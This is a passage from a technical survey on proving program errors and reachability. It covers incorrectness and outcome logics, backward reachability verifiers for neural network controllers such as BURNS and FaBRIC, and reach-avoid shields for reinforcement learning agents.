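Ball applied his method to the partition function of QuickSort, a sorting algorithm. The function moves values no greater than the array's first element, the pivot, to the front. The index lo moves up past the small values, and the index hi moves down past the large ones. In Ball's version, the loop that moves lo doesn't check whether lo has passed the end of the array. If no element is greater than the pivot, the program reads beyond the last element.

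The abstraction combines 13 program locations with four yes-or-no conditions from the code, such as "lo < hi". This gives 208 combinations, of which 130 remain because some conditions exclude each other. The may transitions lead to 49 of these, which form the outer approximation. Of those 49, Ball's rule marks 35 as reachable, and these form the inner approximation. The other 14 are undecided.

Ball then picked ten abstract paths that lead to the 35 states and used the program CBMC to find an input array for each. Two of the ten arrays made the function read past the end of the array. One was [0, −7, −8], where −7 and −8 are both below the pivot 0, so lo moves past them and out of the array. The ten runs visited 44 of the 49 states.

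The runs matter because the example doesn't meet the condition on start states. The function always begins with lo = 1, but its abstract start states also contain states with lo = 2. The rule alone therefore doesn't prove that the 35 states are reachable, whereas a run proves that every state it visits is reachable.

With the missing check added, the outer approximation had 56 states and the inner one 37. New tests reached all 37 and six of the remaining 19. Ball then added three conditions about the array near the point where lo and hi cross, and the two approximations became equal. His tests then visited every reachable abstract state, although visiting an abstract state tests only some of its concrete states.

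### Two logics for proving errors

The two must transitions also have counterparts in program logics, which prove statements about a program r in the form of triples. A triple has a precondition P, which describes states before r runs, and a postcondition Q, which describes states afterwards. The set post(P) contains all the states in which a run from P can end, and pre(Q) contains all the states from which at least one run ends in Q.

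| Logic | Notation | Condition | Meaning | Matching transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoare logic (1969) | {P} r {Q} | post(P) ⊆ Q | Every run from P that ends, ends in Q | None |
| Incorrectness logic (2020) | [P] r [Q] | Q ⊆ post(P) | Every state in Q is the result of some run from P | Backward must |
| Sufficient incorrectness logic (2023) | ⟪P⟫ r ⟪Q⟫ | P ⊆ pre(Q) | Every state in P has some run that ends in Q | Forward must |

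In Hoare logic, the postcondition Q is an outer approximation of a program's results, whereas in Peter O'Hearn's incorrectness logic it is an inner one, so if Q describes an error, the error can really happen. Incorrectness logic gives its formulas the same meaning as reverse Hoare logic, which de Vries and Koutavas published in 2011 to prove programs correct, for instance to show that a shuffling function can produce every possible order. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (Ascari, Bruni and colleagues, 2023) instead describes the starting states that can lead to an error.

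Consider a program that runs x := x + 2 and then fails if x is greater than 3. The allowed starts are 0, 1 and 2. A proof in incorrectness logic works forward:

1. [0 ≤ x ≤ 2] x := x + 2 [2 ≤ x ≤ 4], because 2, 3 and 4 come from 0, 1 and 2.
2. [2 ≤ x ≤ 4] check [error with x = 4], because only 4 fails the check.
3. Joining the two gives [0 ≤ x ≤ 2] program [error with x = 4].

In sufficient incorrectness logic, the proof can work backward from the error:

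1. ⟪x > 3⟫ check ⟪error⟫, because every value above 3 fails.
2. ⟪x > 1⟫ x := x + 2 ⟪x > 3⟫, because x + 2 is greater than 3 exactly when x is greater than 1.
3. Joining the two gives ⟪x > 1⟫ program ⟪error⟫.

The only allowed start above 1 is 2, so an engineer knows where to begin debugging. The incorrectness triple proves the same error but doesn't identify which start causes it. It remains true with the wider precondition −100 ≤ x ≤ 100, although most of those values are harmless or not allowed.

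To confirm an alarm with incorrectness logic, an engineer must check that the precondition P contains only allowed starting states. With sufficient incorrectness logic, P need only contain at least one. An engineer can also use incorrectness logic for the first part of a program and sufficient incorrectness logic for the rest. If the postcondition of the first part and the precondition of the second share a state, a real run passes through that state to the error.

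To save time, an analysis can drop final states under incorrectness logic and initial states under sufficient incorrectness logic. This difference influenced which logic came first. Ascari and colleagues recount that Derek Dreyer and Ralf Jung suggested sufficient incorrectness triples to O'Hearn at a conference in Lisbon in 2019. These triples didn't suit Pulse, a bug finder developed at Facebook that leaves some program paths unanalysed, whereas incorrectness logic did.

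In a program that makes random or otherwise unpredictable choices, sufficient incorrectness logic guarantees only that at least one run from each start in P reaches the error. If the example program ran its check only when a coin came up heads, the triple ⟪x > 1⟫ program ⟪error⟫ would still hold, but a single test from x = 2 might pass. For deterministic programs that always end, Ascari and colleagues show that their triples are equivalent to Hoare triples with the error as the postcondition.

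### Proving that an alarm is false

Incorrectness logic can confirm an alarm but can't dismiss one. *Calculational Design of [In]Correctness Transformational Program Logics by Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2024) illustrates this with a factorial program. The program starts with f = 1 and, while n is not 0, multiplies f by n and then subtracts 1 from n. The specification requires f to be positive when the loop ends.

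The program meets this specification. If n starts at 0 or above, f ends as the factorial of n, which is positive. If n starts below 0, it moves further from 0 at every step, so the loop never ends. But an interval analysis that allows any integer n can't exclude a final f of 0 or less, so it raises a spurious alarm.

To dismiss the alarm, someone has to prove that negative starts never reach the loop's exit. In incorrectness logic, the only true triple about the final states of those runs has an empty postcondition. A triple with an empty postcondition is true of every program, so it proves nothing. Hoare logic can dismiss the alarm with two triples:

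- {n ≥ 0 and f = 1} loop {f > 0}
- {n < 0 and f = 1} loop {false}, which means that no run from a negative n reaches the exit.

Cousot's objection is correct, and it applies to every inner approximation. He accepts that Hoare logic can handle the problem but doesn't want to need two logics. His own solution adds "never ends" to the possible results, so that an inner approximation can include it. This is enough to dismiss the alarm in his example, but only if the proof covers each negative starting value separately and the program is deterministic. In a nondeterministic program, one run might go on forever while another from the same starting value reaches the exit.

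The alarm is spurious only because Cousot's model uses mathematical integers. It would be real for the same loop in Java with 32-bit integers, which wrap around when they become too large. Started with n = 17, that loop ends with f = −288,522,240.

One finite abstract model can be used both to dismiss an alarm and to confirm it. The alarm is false if no path of may transitions leads to the error, and it is real if a path has the shape that Ball's rule requires. Godefroid states in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification* that checking such a model takes no more computation than checking a traditional abstraction, which can prove only properties that hold for all runs.

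*Outcome Logic* (Zilberstein, Dreyer and Silva, 2023) proposed a single logic for correctness and errors before Cousot's paper appeared. Its example is a program that requests memory and writes a 1 into it, but crashes if the request fails. A Hoare triple with the postcondition "success or crash" would be true even if no run crashed. With outcome logic's stronger connective, ⊕, the postcondition "success ⊕ crash" is true only if both results occur. Proving "crash ⊕ anything" confirms the alarm without describing the other runs. Dismissing an alarm requires a postcondition that covers every result and excludes the error.

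Zilberstein and colleagues prove that outcome logic can disprove any false triple written in it. For the factorial program, the postcondition must also allow for a loop that never ends, because an ordinary condition such as f > 0 requires at least one result and a negative n produces none.

Ascari and colleagues found a practical limit in the 2023 rules of outcome logic. Their example is a program with two branches, one that sets x to 0 and can run only if y is 0, and one that sets y to 0 and can run only if x is 0. If x or y is 0 at the start, some run ends with both at 0. They proved this easily in their own logic but couldn't derive the corresponding triple in outcome logic. They note that a revised version of outcome logic, then under development, would add a rule for such cases.

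*The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (Baldan, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer logic that turns a whole analysis into a proof. It applies to abstract interpretation, the general method behind interval analysis and many similar ones. The logic covers both Hoare logic and incorrectness logic, and it switches from outer to inner approximations by reversing the order in which it compares sets. A tool could therefore use one framework to confirm and dismiss alarms, but each verdict would still need its own proof.

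The main difficulty for Baldan and colleagues was combining cases, which an earlier paper by Cousot and others had identified as a problem. Squaring either a negative or a positive number gives a positive result, but an abstraction without a category for "not zero" has to combine the two cases into "any integer". The combined statement is false, because the square of 0 is not positive. Their logic allows such a combination only if it passes a test called density, and this one fails because neither case covers 0.

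### Bug finders in industry

Ascari and colleagues report that professional programmers distrust tools with many false alarms. Microsoft's Prefix and CodeContracts use code annotations to reduce false alarms, but writing the annotations can take too much effort. Microsoft's SAGE, described in a 2012 paper, looks for security bugs by combining a solver with real executions. Meta's security tools Zoncolan (described in 2019), Pysa (2019) and Mariana Trench (2021) include a backward analysis that sufficient incorrectness logic formalises.

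Incorrectness logic allows no false alarms, but that guarantee covers a tool only if the tool follows the logic's rules and models the program correctly. The use of these tools in large companies is not evidence that their false-alarm rate is low. Measuring the rate requires checking how many of a sample of a tool's reports describe real errors, for example by replaying them.

A correct report about one function may also not matter to the whole program. Suppose a function writes to whatever address its caller supplies. The triple [address = null] function [crash] is true, but perhaps no caller supplies a null address. Zilberstein and colleagues describe a tool from 2022 that reports only *manifest errors*, which can occur regardless of how the rest of the program calls the function, in order to increase the share of reported bugs that developers fix. The memory program above has a manifest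 error because its request for memory can fail whatever happened before. Recognising such errors in incorrectness logic requires a separate algorithm, while outcome logic can express the definition of a manifest error as a single triple.

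## Proving that a fixed controller reaches its goal

After training a neural network to steer a robot, engineers usually keep its weights fixed and want to prove that it reaches the goal from every allowed start. Every start must then be a must-predecessor of the goal, meaning that every run from it reaches the goal, so one successful run isn't enough. The proof needs an inner approximation of the set of must-predecessors that contains all the starts.

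Calculating backward from the goal seems to require running the network in reverse. According to *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), this is hard because the weight matrices generally have no inverse and the activation functions are nonlinear. A forward calculation avoids the problem. Let REACH(X) be an outer approximation of the states the system can be in one step after starting in a set X. If REACH(X) lies inside the goal G, then

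next(X, 1) ⊆ REACH(X) ⊆ G,

and every state in X is a must-predecessor. An outer approximation forward in time therefore gives an inner approximation backward in time.

### Splitting the starts into boxes

The earlier system steps from x to x − x², and the goal is [−0.1, 0.3]. For starting states in [a, b] with a ≥ 0, naive interval arithmetic bounds the next state by [a − b², b − a²]. The table applies this bound to a few boxes, which are intervals in one dimension.

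| Starts | Bound after one step | Inside the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.2] | [−0.04, 0.2] | Yes |
| [0.2, 0.3] | [0.11, 0.26] | Yes |
| [0.3, 0.4] | [0.14, 0.31] | No |
| [0.3, 0.35] | [0.1775, 0.26] | Yes |
| [0.35, 0.4] | [0.19, 0.2775] | Yes |

The true values on the box [0.3, 0.4] run from 0.21 to 0.24, so the box fails only because the bound is too wide. Halving the box narrows the bound enough for both halves to pass. Together, the certified boxes prove that every start from 0 to 0.4 reaches the goal in one step.

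The exact set of predecessors is about [−0.092, 1.092], so a box with either endpoint in its interior stays undecided however small splitting makes it. Other boxes can be ruled out entirely. For example, starts in [1.2, 1.3] have the bound [−0.49, −0.14], which lies entirely outside the goal, so none of them reaches it after one step. Discarding all such boxes leaves an outer approximation, so the same calculation bounds the set of predecessors from inside and outside.

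*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) sorts pieces of a network's input space in this way, but with linear bounds instead of intervals. On [0, 0.4], for example, x − x² lies between the parallel lines 0.6x and 0.6x + 0.04. This gives the bound [0, 0.28], which certifies the whole box without splitting it. If a piece remains undecided, BernBRS still keeps the part where the upper line stays within the goal's limits.

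The main obstacle is the number of pieces. In a network with 400 neurons, halving every neuron's range of inputs could produce 2⁴⁰⁰ pieces. Albool and Shoukry's program estimates which split would narrow the bounds most, and splitting p neurons together creates at most 2p + 1 pieces. The method needs networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials, so Albool and Shoukry built stand-ins for other systems, including a network that imitates part of the language model TinyBERT. The proofs apply to the stand-ins, and only experiments show how closely the stand-ins match the originals.

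### Measuring the distance to the nearest failure

An engineer can also find the starting states that succeed by ruling out those that might fail. Le Mézo and colleagues do this for continuous-time systems by computing an outer approximation of the starting states that never reach the target. Every starting state outside that approximation must reach the target.

BURNS, an algorithm by Sidrane and Tumova, applies the same idea to a system that moves in discrete steps and is controlled by a neural network. It picks a starting state that reaches the goal in simulation, then finds the distance to the nearest starting state that doesn't. Every starting state closer than that must reach the goal, so these states form a ball of must-predecessors.

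For x − x² and the goal [−0.1, 0.3], a simulated start of 0.2 has its nearest failure just below −0.092, about 0.292 away, so the ball is roughly [−0.092, 0.492]. A start of 0.5 is about 0.592 from the failures on both sides, and its ball covers the whole set of predecessors. The size of the ball therefore depends heavily on the sample, and BURNS uses several samples per time step.

To find the nearest failure, BURNS solves a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem with linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers can find the best solution to such a problem, whereas a general nonlinear search might stop at a failure that isn't the nearest. Three parts of the system have to fit this form:

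- **The network.** Suppose a ReLU neuron has an input z between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, and an output y. BURNS adds a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1, with the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ and y ≤ z − l(1 − δ). If δ is 1, they force y = z, and if δ is 0, they force y = 0.
- **The dynamics.** A tool called OVERT encloses each curved function between bounds made of straight pieces. The program may then choose any value between the bounds, so it considers every real step and some impossible ones.
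- **The failure.** A polytope is a region with flat sides, given by inequalities aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ. A state is outside the polytope or on its edge if the largest of the values aᵢ·x − bᵢ is at least 0. Another set of 0-or-1 variables expresses this maximum.

For a sample x_d and k time steps, the program is then:

minimise ε, subject to ‖x − x_d‖ ≤ ε, x₀ = f^k(x), and x₀ not in the interior of G.

Here x₀ is the final state and f^k applies the step k times.

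The impossible steps can only make the ball smaller, because the program counts a start as failing if any enclosed run fails. For example, if the enclosure of x − x² has an error of 0.02 either way, a start counts as failing once the true value drops below −0.08, and the radius around 0.5 shrinks from 0.592 to about 0.574. If the program instead accepted a start whenever at least one enclosed run succeeded, the same error would enlarge the set and could add starts that miss the goal.

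Sidrane and Tumova assume that the solver finds the true minimum. If it stops early, the ball can still be too large, because the nearest failure found so far gives only an upper limit on the safe radius. An engineer should then use the lower bound that the solver has already proved.

The enclosures are valid only within a chosen region of states, the domain. Sidrane and Tumova set it from simulated runs and enlarge it if it is too small. An engineer also has to check that the balls and all the runs from them stay inside the domain. Otherwise, the program might miss failures outside it.

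To handle several time steps, BURNS chains copies of the network and the dynamics and compares the last state with the original goal. Because it doesn't compute each inner set from the previous one, states left out of one set don't shrink the next. But the problem for step t has about t times as many variables as the problem for one step.

### Checking that the balls cover every start

The union of the balls from all the time steps has an irregular shape, and every start must lie inside it. BURNS checks this by searching for a start outside every ball. If the solver proves that none exists, every start reaches the goal at some step. The balls in BURNS are boxes because it measures distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. Each box has 2n sides in n dimensions, so k steps with m samples each require 2n × k × m binary variables.

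The test counts a point on the edge of a ball as outside, so two balls that only touch leave a gap and must overlap to pass. If the solver finds an uncovered start, the engineer can simulate a run from it. If the run reaches the goal, that start can serve as the next sample. If the run does not reach the goal within the allowed steps, the claim is false.

Sidrane and Tumova tested BURNS on a robot that moves in a plane at constant speed. A neural network with three layers of ten neurons sets its direction once a second, and the goal is the rectangle [4, 6] × [6, 7]. They computed inner sets for up to seven steps and checked two squares of starting positions, A = [−1.5, −1] × [4.1, 4.6] and B = [−2.25, −1.75] × [3.5, 4]. They estimated coverage using 10,000 random points per step.

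| Samples per step | Time for all sets | Share of the true predecessors covered | Square A | Square B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 minutes | 59% | Not proved | Not proved |
| 15 | 8.5 minutes | 88% | Proved | Not proved |
| 25 | 13.2 minutes | 94% | Proved | Not proved |

Each cover check took less than 0.1 seconds. A failed check doesn't prove that a square is unsafe. Square A failed with five samples, although every starting state in it reaches the goal. Square B's failed check therefore doesn't prove that it is unsafe, although Sidrane and Tumova call it unsafe in their illustration.

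The seventh step alone took more than half of the solving time, so longer horizons quickly become impractical. With 15 samples, coverage also fell from 85% one step before the goal to 64% seven steps before it. Sidrane and Tumova attribute this drop to errors that build up in the enclosure.

### SHARP, CRISP and CLEAN

FaBRIC, the verifier by Akinwande and colleagues, picks a candidate box of starting states and then tests it with a forward bound. It looks for candidates inside an outer approximation of the may-predecessors, which leaves less space to search.

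FaBRIC computes this outer set as a box by finding the smallest and largest value each coordinate can have in a state that may reach the goal. It then repeats the calculation with that box as the new domain, because enclosures of curved functions are tighter over a smaller region.

The effect was largest for a model of an aircraft's attitude with six state variables. After five backward steps, FaBRIC's outer set had a volume of 125, while the outer set from an earlier method, HyBReach-MILP, had a volume of about 373,000, or 63% of the domain. HyBReach-MILP often ran out of time, which made its sets looser.

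FaBRIC offers three ways to choose the candidate. Suppose the outer set is [0, 1], and starting states at or below 0.4 or at or above 0.6 reach the goal, while those in between miss it.

SHARP shrinks the outer box around its fixed centre until the forward bound fits inside the goal. It can shrink each dimension by a different amount. The method is simple but needs many forward calculations. In the example it finds no such box, because every box centred at 0.5 contains a starting state that misses the goal.

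CRISP needs fewer forward calculations. It spreads sample points over the outer set and keeps those that reach the goal. It then takes the largest box inside their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. This box can be off-centre, but the hull includes any gaps between the kept points. In the example, the box would be about [0, 1], so it would fail the forward test.

CLEAN looks for the largest box that contains none of the samples that miss the goal. In the example, this gives a box close to [0, 0.4] or [0.6, 1]. The search is harder because the program must determine which side of the box each of these samples lies on, and the number of 0-or-1 variables grows with the number of samples and dimensions.

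CRISP and CLEAN accept a candidate box only if its forward bound lies inside the goal, because samples alone prove nothing about the initial states between them. If a box fails this test, they search again within it, and after a fixed number of attempts (ten in the experiments) they return the empty set.

Akinwande and colleagues compared the methods over five backward steps on a moving cart, a simple car and the aircraft model. The table gives the results for medium-sized networks.

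| Method | Cart: time, volume | Car: time, volume | Aircraft: time, volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| BURNS | 33 s, 0.00064 | 1,524 s, none | Failed |
| SHARP | 7 s, 0.00002 | 126 s, 0.0059 | 18,528 s, 0.00013 |
| CRISP | 9 s, 0.00038 | 117 s, 0.0343 | 5,724 s, 0.00067 |
| CLEAN | 7 s, 0.000002 | 36 s, 0.0147 | 14,280 s, 0.00045 |

CRISP is the best default on these results. CLEAN found a larger set only for the car with the largest network. BURNS did best on the cart, but Akinwande and colleagues had to reimplement it from its description. They also point out that, unlike theirs, it doesn't check its sets with a separate forward test.

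Much of BURNS's trouble with the aircraft comes from drawing samples from the whole domain, which has a volume of about 593,000. Even with the 50 million samples that fitted into memory, the chance that at least one lands in a set as small as CRISP's is about 5%. Drawing the same number from FaBRIC's outer set would give about 270 hits.

### Meeting in the middle

FaBRIC can also divide a proof between forward and backward analysis. It computes F steps forward from the initial states and B steps backward from the goal, where F + B is the total number of steps. If the outer approximation of the forward set lies inside the inner approximation of the backward set, every run reaches the goal.

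For example, in the earlier system x₁ = x₀ + w, with w between −0.2 and 0.2 and the goal [0, 1], runs that start in [0.45, 0.55] are in [0.25, 0.75] after one step. The must-predecessors one step before the goal are [0.2, 0.8]. This set contains [0.25, 0.75], so every run is in the goal after two steps. The result doesn't depend on where the forward and backward analyses meet if the sets are exact, but it can if they are approximate, because the errors grow differently in each direction.

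The proof of safety uses different sets. The forward sets must miss the unsafe set at every step up to F, and the last one must also miss an outer approximation of the states that may enter the unsafe set during the remaining B steps. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), an early description of the method, defined only must-predecessors and mistakenly used them for safety too. That would declare a starting state safe when only some gusts of wind lead from it to a crash. The optimisation problem in that paper nevertheless computed may-predecessors, and the later paper defines both.

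Backward steps take longer than forward ones, so Akinwande and colleagues made at most a quarter of the steps backward. They compared FaBRIC with forward analysis alone, again using medium-sized networks. A single forward analysis checks both the goal and safety, but FaBRIC needs a separate run for each.

| System | Forward and backward steps | Forward analysis alone | FaBRIC, goal | FaBRIC, safety |
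|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 15 + 5 | 2.2 s | 10 s | 6.6 s |
| Car | 47 + 3 | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s |
| Aircraft | 8 + 2 | 5,823 s | 7,350 s | 3,459 s |

The time needed for both proofs is the sum of the last two columns. By that measure, FaBRIC is about twice as fast for the car, almost four times as fast with the largest car network, and slower for the cart and the aircraft. It seems worth trying when the horizon is long and forward analysis is already slow, as with the car's 50 steps. Three systems are too few to say more, and FaBRIC can't yet choose the division automatically.

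### When the inner set shrinks to nothing

After five backward steps, CRISP's inner set for the aircraft had less than 0.1% of the goal's volume, which corresponds to about 30% of the goal's width in each of the six dimensions. Small losses at each step compound quickly when there are many dimensions. If an algorithm used each inner set as the next target and kept 80% of the width in every dimension at each step, five steps would leave about 0.12% of the volume.

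If the set becomes empty, the engineer has to check whether any must-predecessors exist. With a disturbance, there may be none, as in the system x₁ = x₀ + w three steps before the goal. The engineer would then need a larger goal, a smaller disturbance or a better controller.

Without a disturbance, one simulated run that reaches the goal proves that the exact set isn't empty, so the approximation must have lost it. There are several remedies:

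- Analyse several steps together instead of using each inner set as the next target.
- Use more samples and combine many small boxes instead of looking for one large box.
- Replace some of the backward steps with forward steps.

A Lyapunov function can remove the need for the backward steps. This function, V, is 0 at a resting point and positive everywhere else, and it decreases with every step the system takes. If the goal contains a region around the resting point, proving that the system converges to that point also proves that it reaches the goal. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses V to find an inner approximation of the set of starting states from which the system converges.

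A verifier first proves that V decreases throughout some region X. A run might still leave X, so the method also takes a larger region that contains every state reachable from X in one step. Let c* be the lowest value of V in the part of the larger region outside X. For any positive c below c*, the states with V < c form the inner approximation. A run that starts there can't leave X, because V would have to rise to at least c*.

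For example, let the system step from x to −0.8x, with V = |x| and X = [−1, 2]. One step takes X to [−1.6, 0.8], so a run can leave X only by landing between −1.6 and −1. V is at least 1 there, so starts with |x| < c are safe for any c below 1. This set excludes the start 1.9, which leads to −1.52, outside X, where the verifier hasn't checked V.

This set doesn't shrink as the number of steps grows. But it gives no deadline for reaching the goal, and the basic version assumes no disturbance. Akinwande and colleagues also note that such functions are often hard to find.

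### When a shield can override the network

A proof about the network alone doesn't apply once a shield can replace the network's actions. Suppose the network moves a trolley forward by 0.5 at every step, and the goal is [2, 3]. Starting from 1, the trolley reaches the goal in two steps. Now suppose a shield keeps the trolley where it is whenever its next stop would be between 1.4 and 1.6, where it would block a door. The trolley then stays at 1 forever, because its next stop would be 1.5.

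*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) distinguishes between the set of states from which some allowed control leads to a target and the set from which a particular network's control does. A shielded system needs its own set, because its actions come partly from the network and partly from the shield. Akinwande and colleagues assume that the network alone sets the action, so an engineer has to add the shield to their model.

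BURNS already contains the necessary parts. Let v be the network's action, r the shield's replacement, and K a polytope that contains the pairs of state and action that the shield blocks. The encoding needs another 0-or-1 variable s:

- If s = 1, the pair (x, v) is in K and the system performs r.
- If s = 0, the pair is outside K or on its edge and the system performs v.

For the trolley, K contains all pairs with 1.4 ≤ x + v ≤ 1.6. On the edge of K, the program allows either value of s. This is safe because the proof must then hold for both actions. If the shield instead limits the action to a range from a to b, the action becomes max(a, min(v, b)), which BURNS can encode directly.

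Some shields allow several replacement actions or choose one at random. The proof must then treat the choice like a disturbance and cover every action the shield might select.

A shield may also depend on the past. In the earlier hot-water tank, the valve has to keep each setting for three seconds, so the water level alone doesn't determine which actions the shield allows. The state also has to include the valve's setting and the time since it last changed.

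In FaBRIC, the forward bound should include the shield, because otherwise the proof is about the wrong system. The samples should include it too, so that the program doesn't waste time on poor candidates.

Shields also make the forward bounds looser, because they cause jumps. From just below 0.9, the trolley moves to just below 1.4, but from just above 0.9 it doesn't move. For the starts [0.85, 0.95], the smallest interval that contains every result is [0.9, 1.4], although the trolley can't reach anything between 0.95 and 1.35. Splitting the box at 0.9, where the shield starts to act, removes these unreachable positions from the bounds.

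## Building a shield that keeps the goal reachable

A drone that lands in a field with an empty battery has broken no safety rule, but it will never deliver its package. Its state is a *dead end*, a safe state from which it can no longer reach the goal safely. A shield that enforces only safety can let an agent into dead ends. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield from a game that the system wins if it never visits an unsafe state. An agent that stays in a dead end forever wins this game, so the shield permits the actions that lead there.

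A model with five states shows the difference. The agent starts in s0, and the run ends at the goal g or at the unsafe state Bad.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | a | s1 |
| s0 | b | p |
| s0 | c | s0 |
| s1 | a | g |
| s1 | b | g or Bad, at random |
| p | the only action | p |

The safety shield keeps the agent in {s0, s1, p, g}. It blocks b in s1, which could lead to Bad, but it permits b in s0, which leads into the pocket p. The agent is safe in p but can never leave it to reach g. A shield that also keeps the goal reachable confines the agent to {s0, s1, g}, so it blocks b in s0 as well.

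### Computing the winning region

For a reach-avoid specification, a state is *winning* if some policy reaches the goal from it with probability 1 and enters an unsafe state with probability 0. A winning region contains only winning states, and the maximal winning region contains all of them.

Reaching the goal with probability 1, or "almost surely", is slightly weaker than reaching it in every run. Suppose an action reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. The action could fail forever, so the state is not a must-predecessor of the goal. But the probability of n failures in a row is 1/2ⁿ, which tends to 0, so the state is winning.

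A Markov decision process is a model in which the agent chooses actions and chance decides their outcomes. If it has finitely many states, this algorithm finds the maximal winning region:

1. Let W contain every state that is not unsafe.
2. Call an action allowed if all its possible outcomes lie in W.
3. Start a set R with the goal states. Add every state in W that has an allowed action with at least one outcome in R, and repeat until R stops growing.
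4. If R equals W, stop. Otherwise, replace W with R and go back to step 2.

Write post(s, a) for the possible outcomes of action a in state s, and G for the goal. For a given W, step 3 computes the smallest set R that satisfies

R = G ∪ { s ∈ W : some action a has post(s, a) ⊆ W and post(s, a) ∩ R ≠ ∅ }.

The algorithm returns the largest W for which this R equals W. Such a W is a fixed point, because another round would not change it.

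In the example, W starts as {s0, s1, p, g}. R starts as {g}, then gains s1 and s0 through action a. R never gains p, so W becomes {s0, s1, g}. In the second round, action b is no longer allowed in s0, but a still is, so R equals W and the algorithm stops.

Removing one state can cut off another state's only route to the goal. For example, an extra state q might have only one action, which leads to g or p with equal probability. The first round keeps q, because both outcomes are safe and one of them is the goal. Once p is gone, the action is no longer allowed, so the second round removes q. Every round but the last removes at least one state, so the algorithm always ends.

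The algorithm needs a correct list of possible outcomes, but not their probabilities. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that a shield for safety alone still works if the model contains transitions that the real system lacks, since these only make the shield more cautious. For a reach-avoid shield, they require the model to have exactly the same transitions as the real system. If the model wrongly included a step from p to g, the algorithm would count p as winning and the shield would permit b in s0.

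An engineer who doesn't know the exact transitions can use two lists of outcomes for each action. Step 2 needs an outer approximation, so that the check misses no danger, and step 3 needs an inner one, so that every step towards the goal can really happen. The resulting region may leave out some winning states, but every state in it is winning.

The model may also turn out to be wrong while the system is running. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) writes assumptions about the environment as explicit rules. In one example, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stop when there is methane, so the shield assumes that the two never occur together. If they do, the shield no longer guarantees anything. The program then weakens the assumption that failed and looks for a new shield. If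 none exists, it weakens the requirements too. The new shield keeps the revised goals reachable, but these may be weaker than what the engineer originally wanted.

### A winning region that traps the agent

A program that can't compute the whole winning region may find part of it, called an inner approximation. A shield that keeps the agent inside this part is sound because it never lets the agent into an unsafe state or a dead end, but it may still block the only way to the goal.

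The set {s0, g} is an example. Both states are winning, because the agent can get from s0 to g by taking a twice. But the shield permits only actions whose outcomes all lie in {s0, g}. It blocks a, because s1 is not in the set, and b, because p is not either. Only c remains, so the agent stays in s0 forever. If the model had no action c, the shield would block every action in s0.

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) introduces two conditions that separate these cases. A set is *deadlock-free* if every state in it has an action whose outcomes all lie in the set. It is *productive* if every state in it has a finite path to the goal that stays in the set and uses only such actions.

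| Set | All states winning | Deadlock-free | Productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| {s0, s1, p, g} | No | Yes | No |
| {s0, g} | Yes | Yes | No |
| {s1, g} | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {s0, s1, g} | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A deadlock-free set without unsafe states is enough for safety alone. A reach-avoid shield needs a productive set, though not necessarily the largest one. If the agent starts in s1, the set {s1, g} works.

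An engineer can test an inner approximation by running the algorithm above with W set to the approximation instead of to all safe states. The algorithm returns the approximation's largest productive subset. It reduces {s0, g} to {g}, so a shield built on this set is useless to an agent in s0.

### Why a fair policy reaches the goal

Even a productive region doesn't guarantee that the agent makes progress. In s0, the correct shield permits both a and c, and an agent that always chooses c never reaches the goal. Junges and colleagues therefore assume a *fair* policy, which takes every allowed action infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often.

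Let W be a finite productive region without unsafe states, and let the agent start in W. The shield permits exactly those actions whose outcomes all lie in W. Under any fair policy, the agent then avoids the unsafe states and reaches the goal with probability 1:

1. **The agent stays safe.** Every permitted action keeps it in W, which contains no unsafe state.
2. **A run that never arrives must repeat states.** W is finite, so such a run visits some states infinitely often. Let s be the one with the shortest permitted path to the goal. It has such a path because W is productive.
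3. **The agent keeps trying that path.** Because the policy is fair, the agent takes the first action of the path infinitely often in s. Each time, it moves to the next state on the path, s′, with the same positive probability r. The probability of n misses in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, which tends to 0. With probability 1, the run therefore visits s′ infinitely often, or ends there if s′ is the goal.
4. **This contradicts the choice of s.** The state s′ is closer to the goal than s. The runs that never arrive therefore have a total probability of 0.

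Junges and colleagues sketch a different proof, based on groups of states that a run can enter but never leave. In a finite Markov chain, a run ends up in such a group with probability 1, and productiveness ensures that each group contains the goal. The proof above also covers policies with unlimited memory, which can produce an infinite chain where a run may never settle in such a group.

The shield must permit *every* action that stays in W. The definitions by Junges and colleagues and by Carr and colleagues require only that the permitted actions stay in the region. A shield that permits only c in s0 meets both definitions, and always choosing c is then a fair policy. An engineer who removes actions from a shield, for example to save energy, should check again that a path to the goal remains.

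If the agent tosses a coin between a and c, the chance that it is still in s0 after ten steps is 1 in 1,024. But choosing each action with some positive probability isn't always enough, because the probability can shrink. Suppose the agent chooses a with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. The chance that it never does is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = 1/2,

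so half of the runs stay in s0 forever. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the agent leaves almost surely, but the average waiting time is infinite.

This matters because learning programs often explore less as training goes on. Junges and colleagues write that most reinforcement learning policies are fair because they randomise over all actions. That is plausible for an agent that keeps exploring at a fixed rate, but an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value after training usually isn't fair, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

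The theorem also puts no limit on how many steps it takes to reach the goal. Carr and colleagues point out that engineers can compute shields for a limited number of steps, which do guarantee reaching the goal within that number.

### When the agent can't see its state

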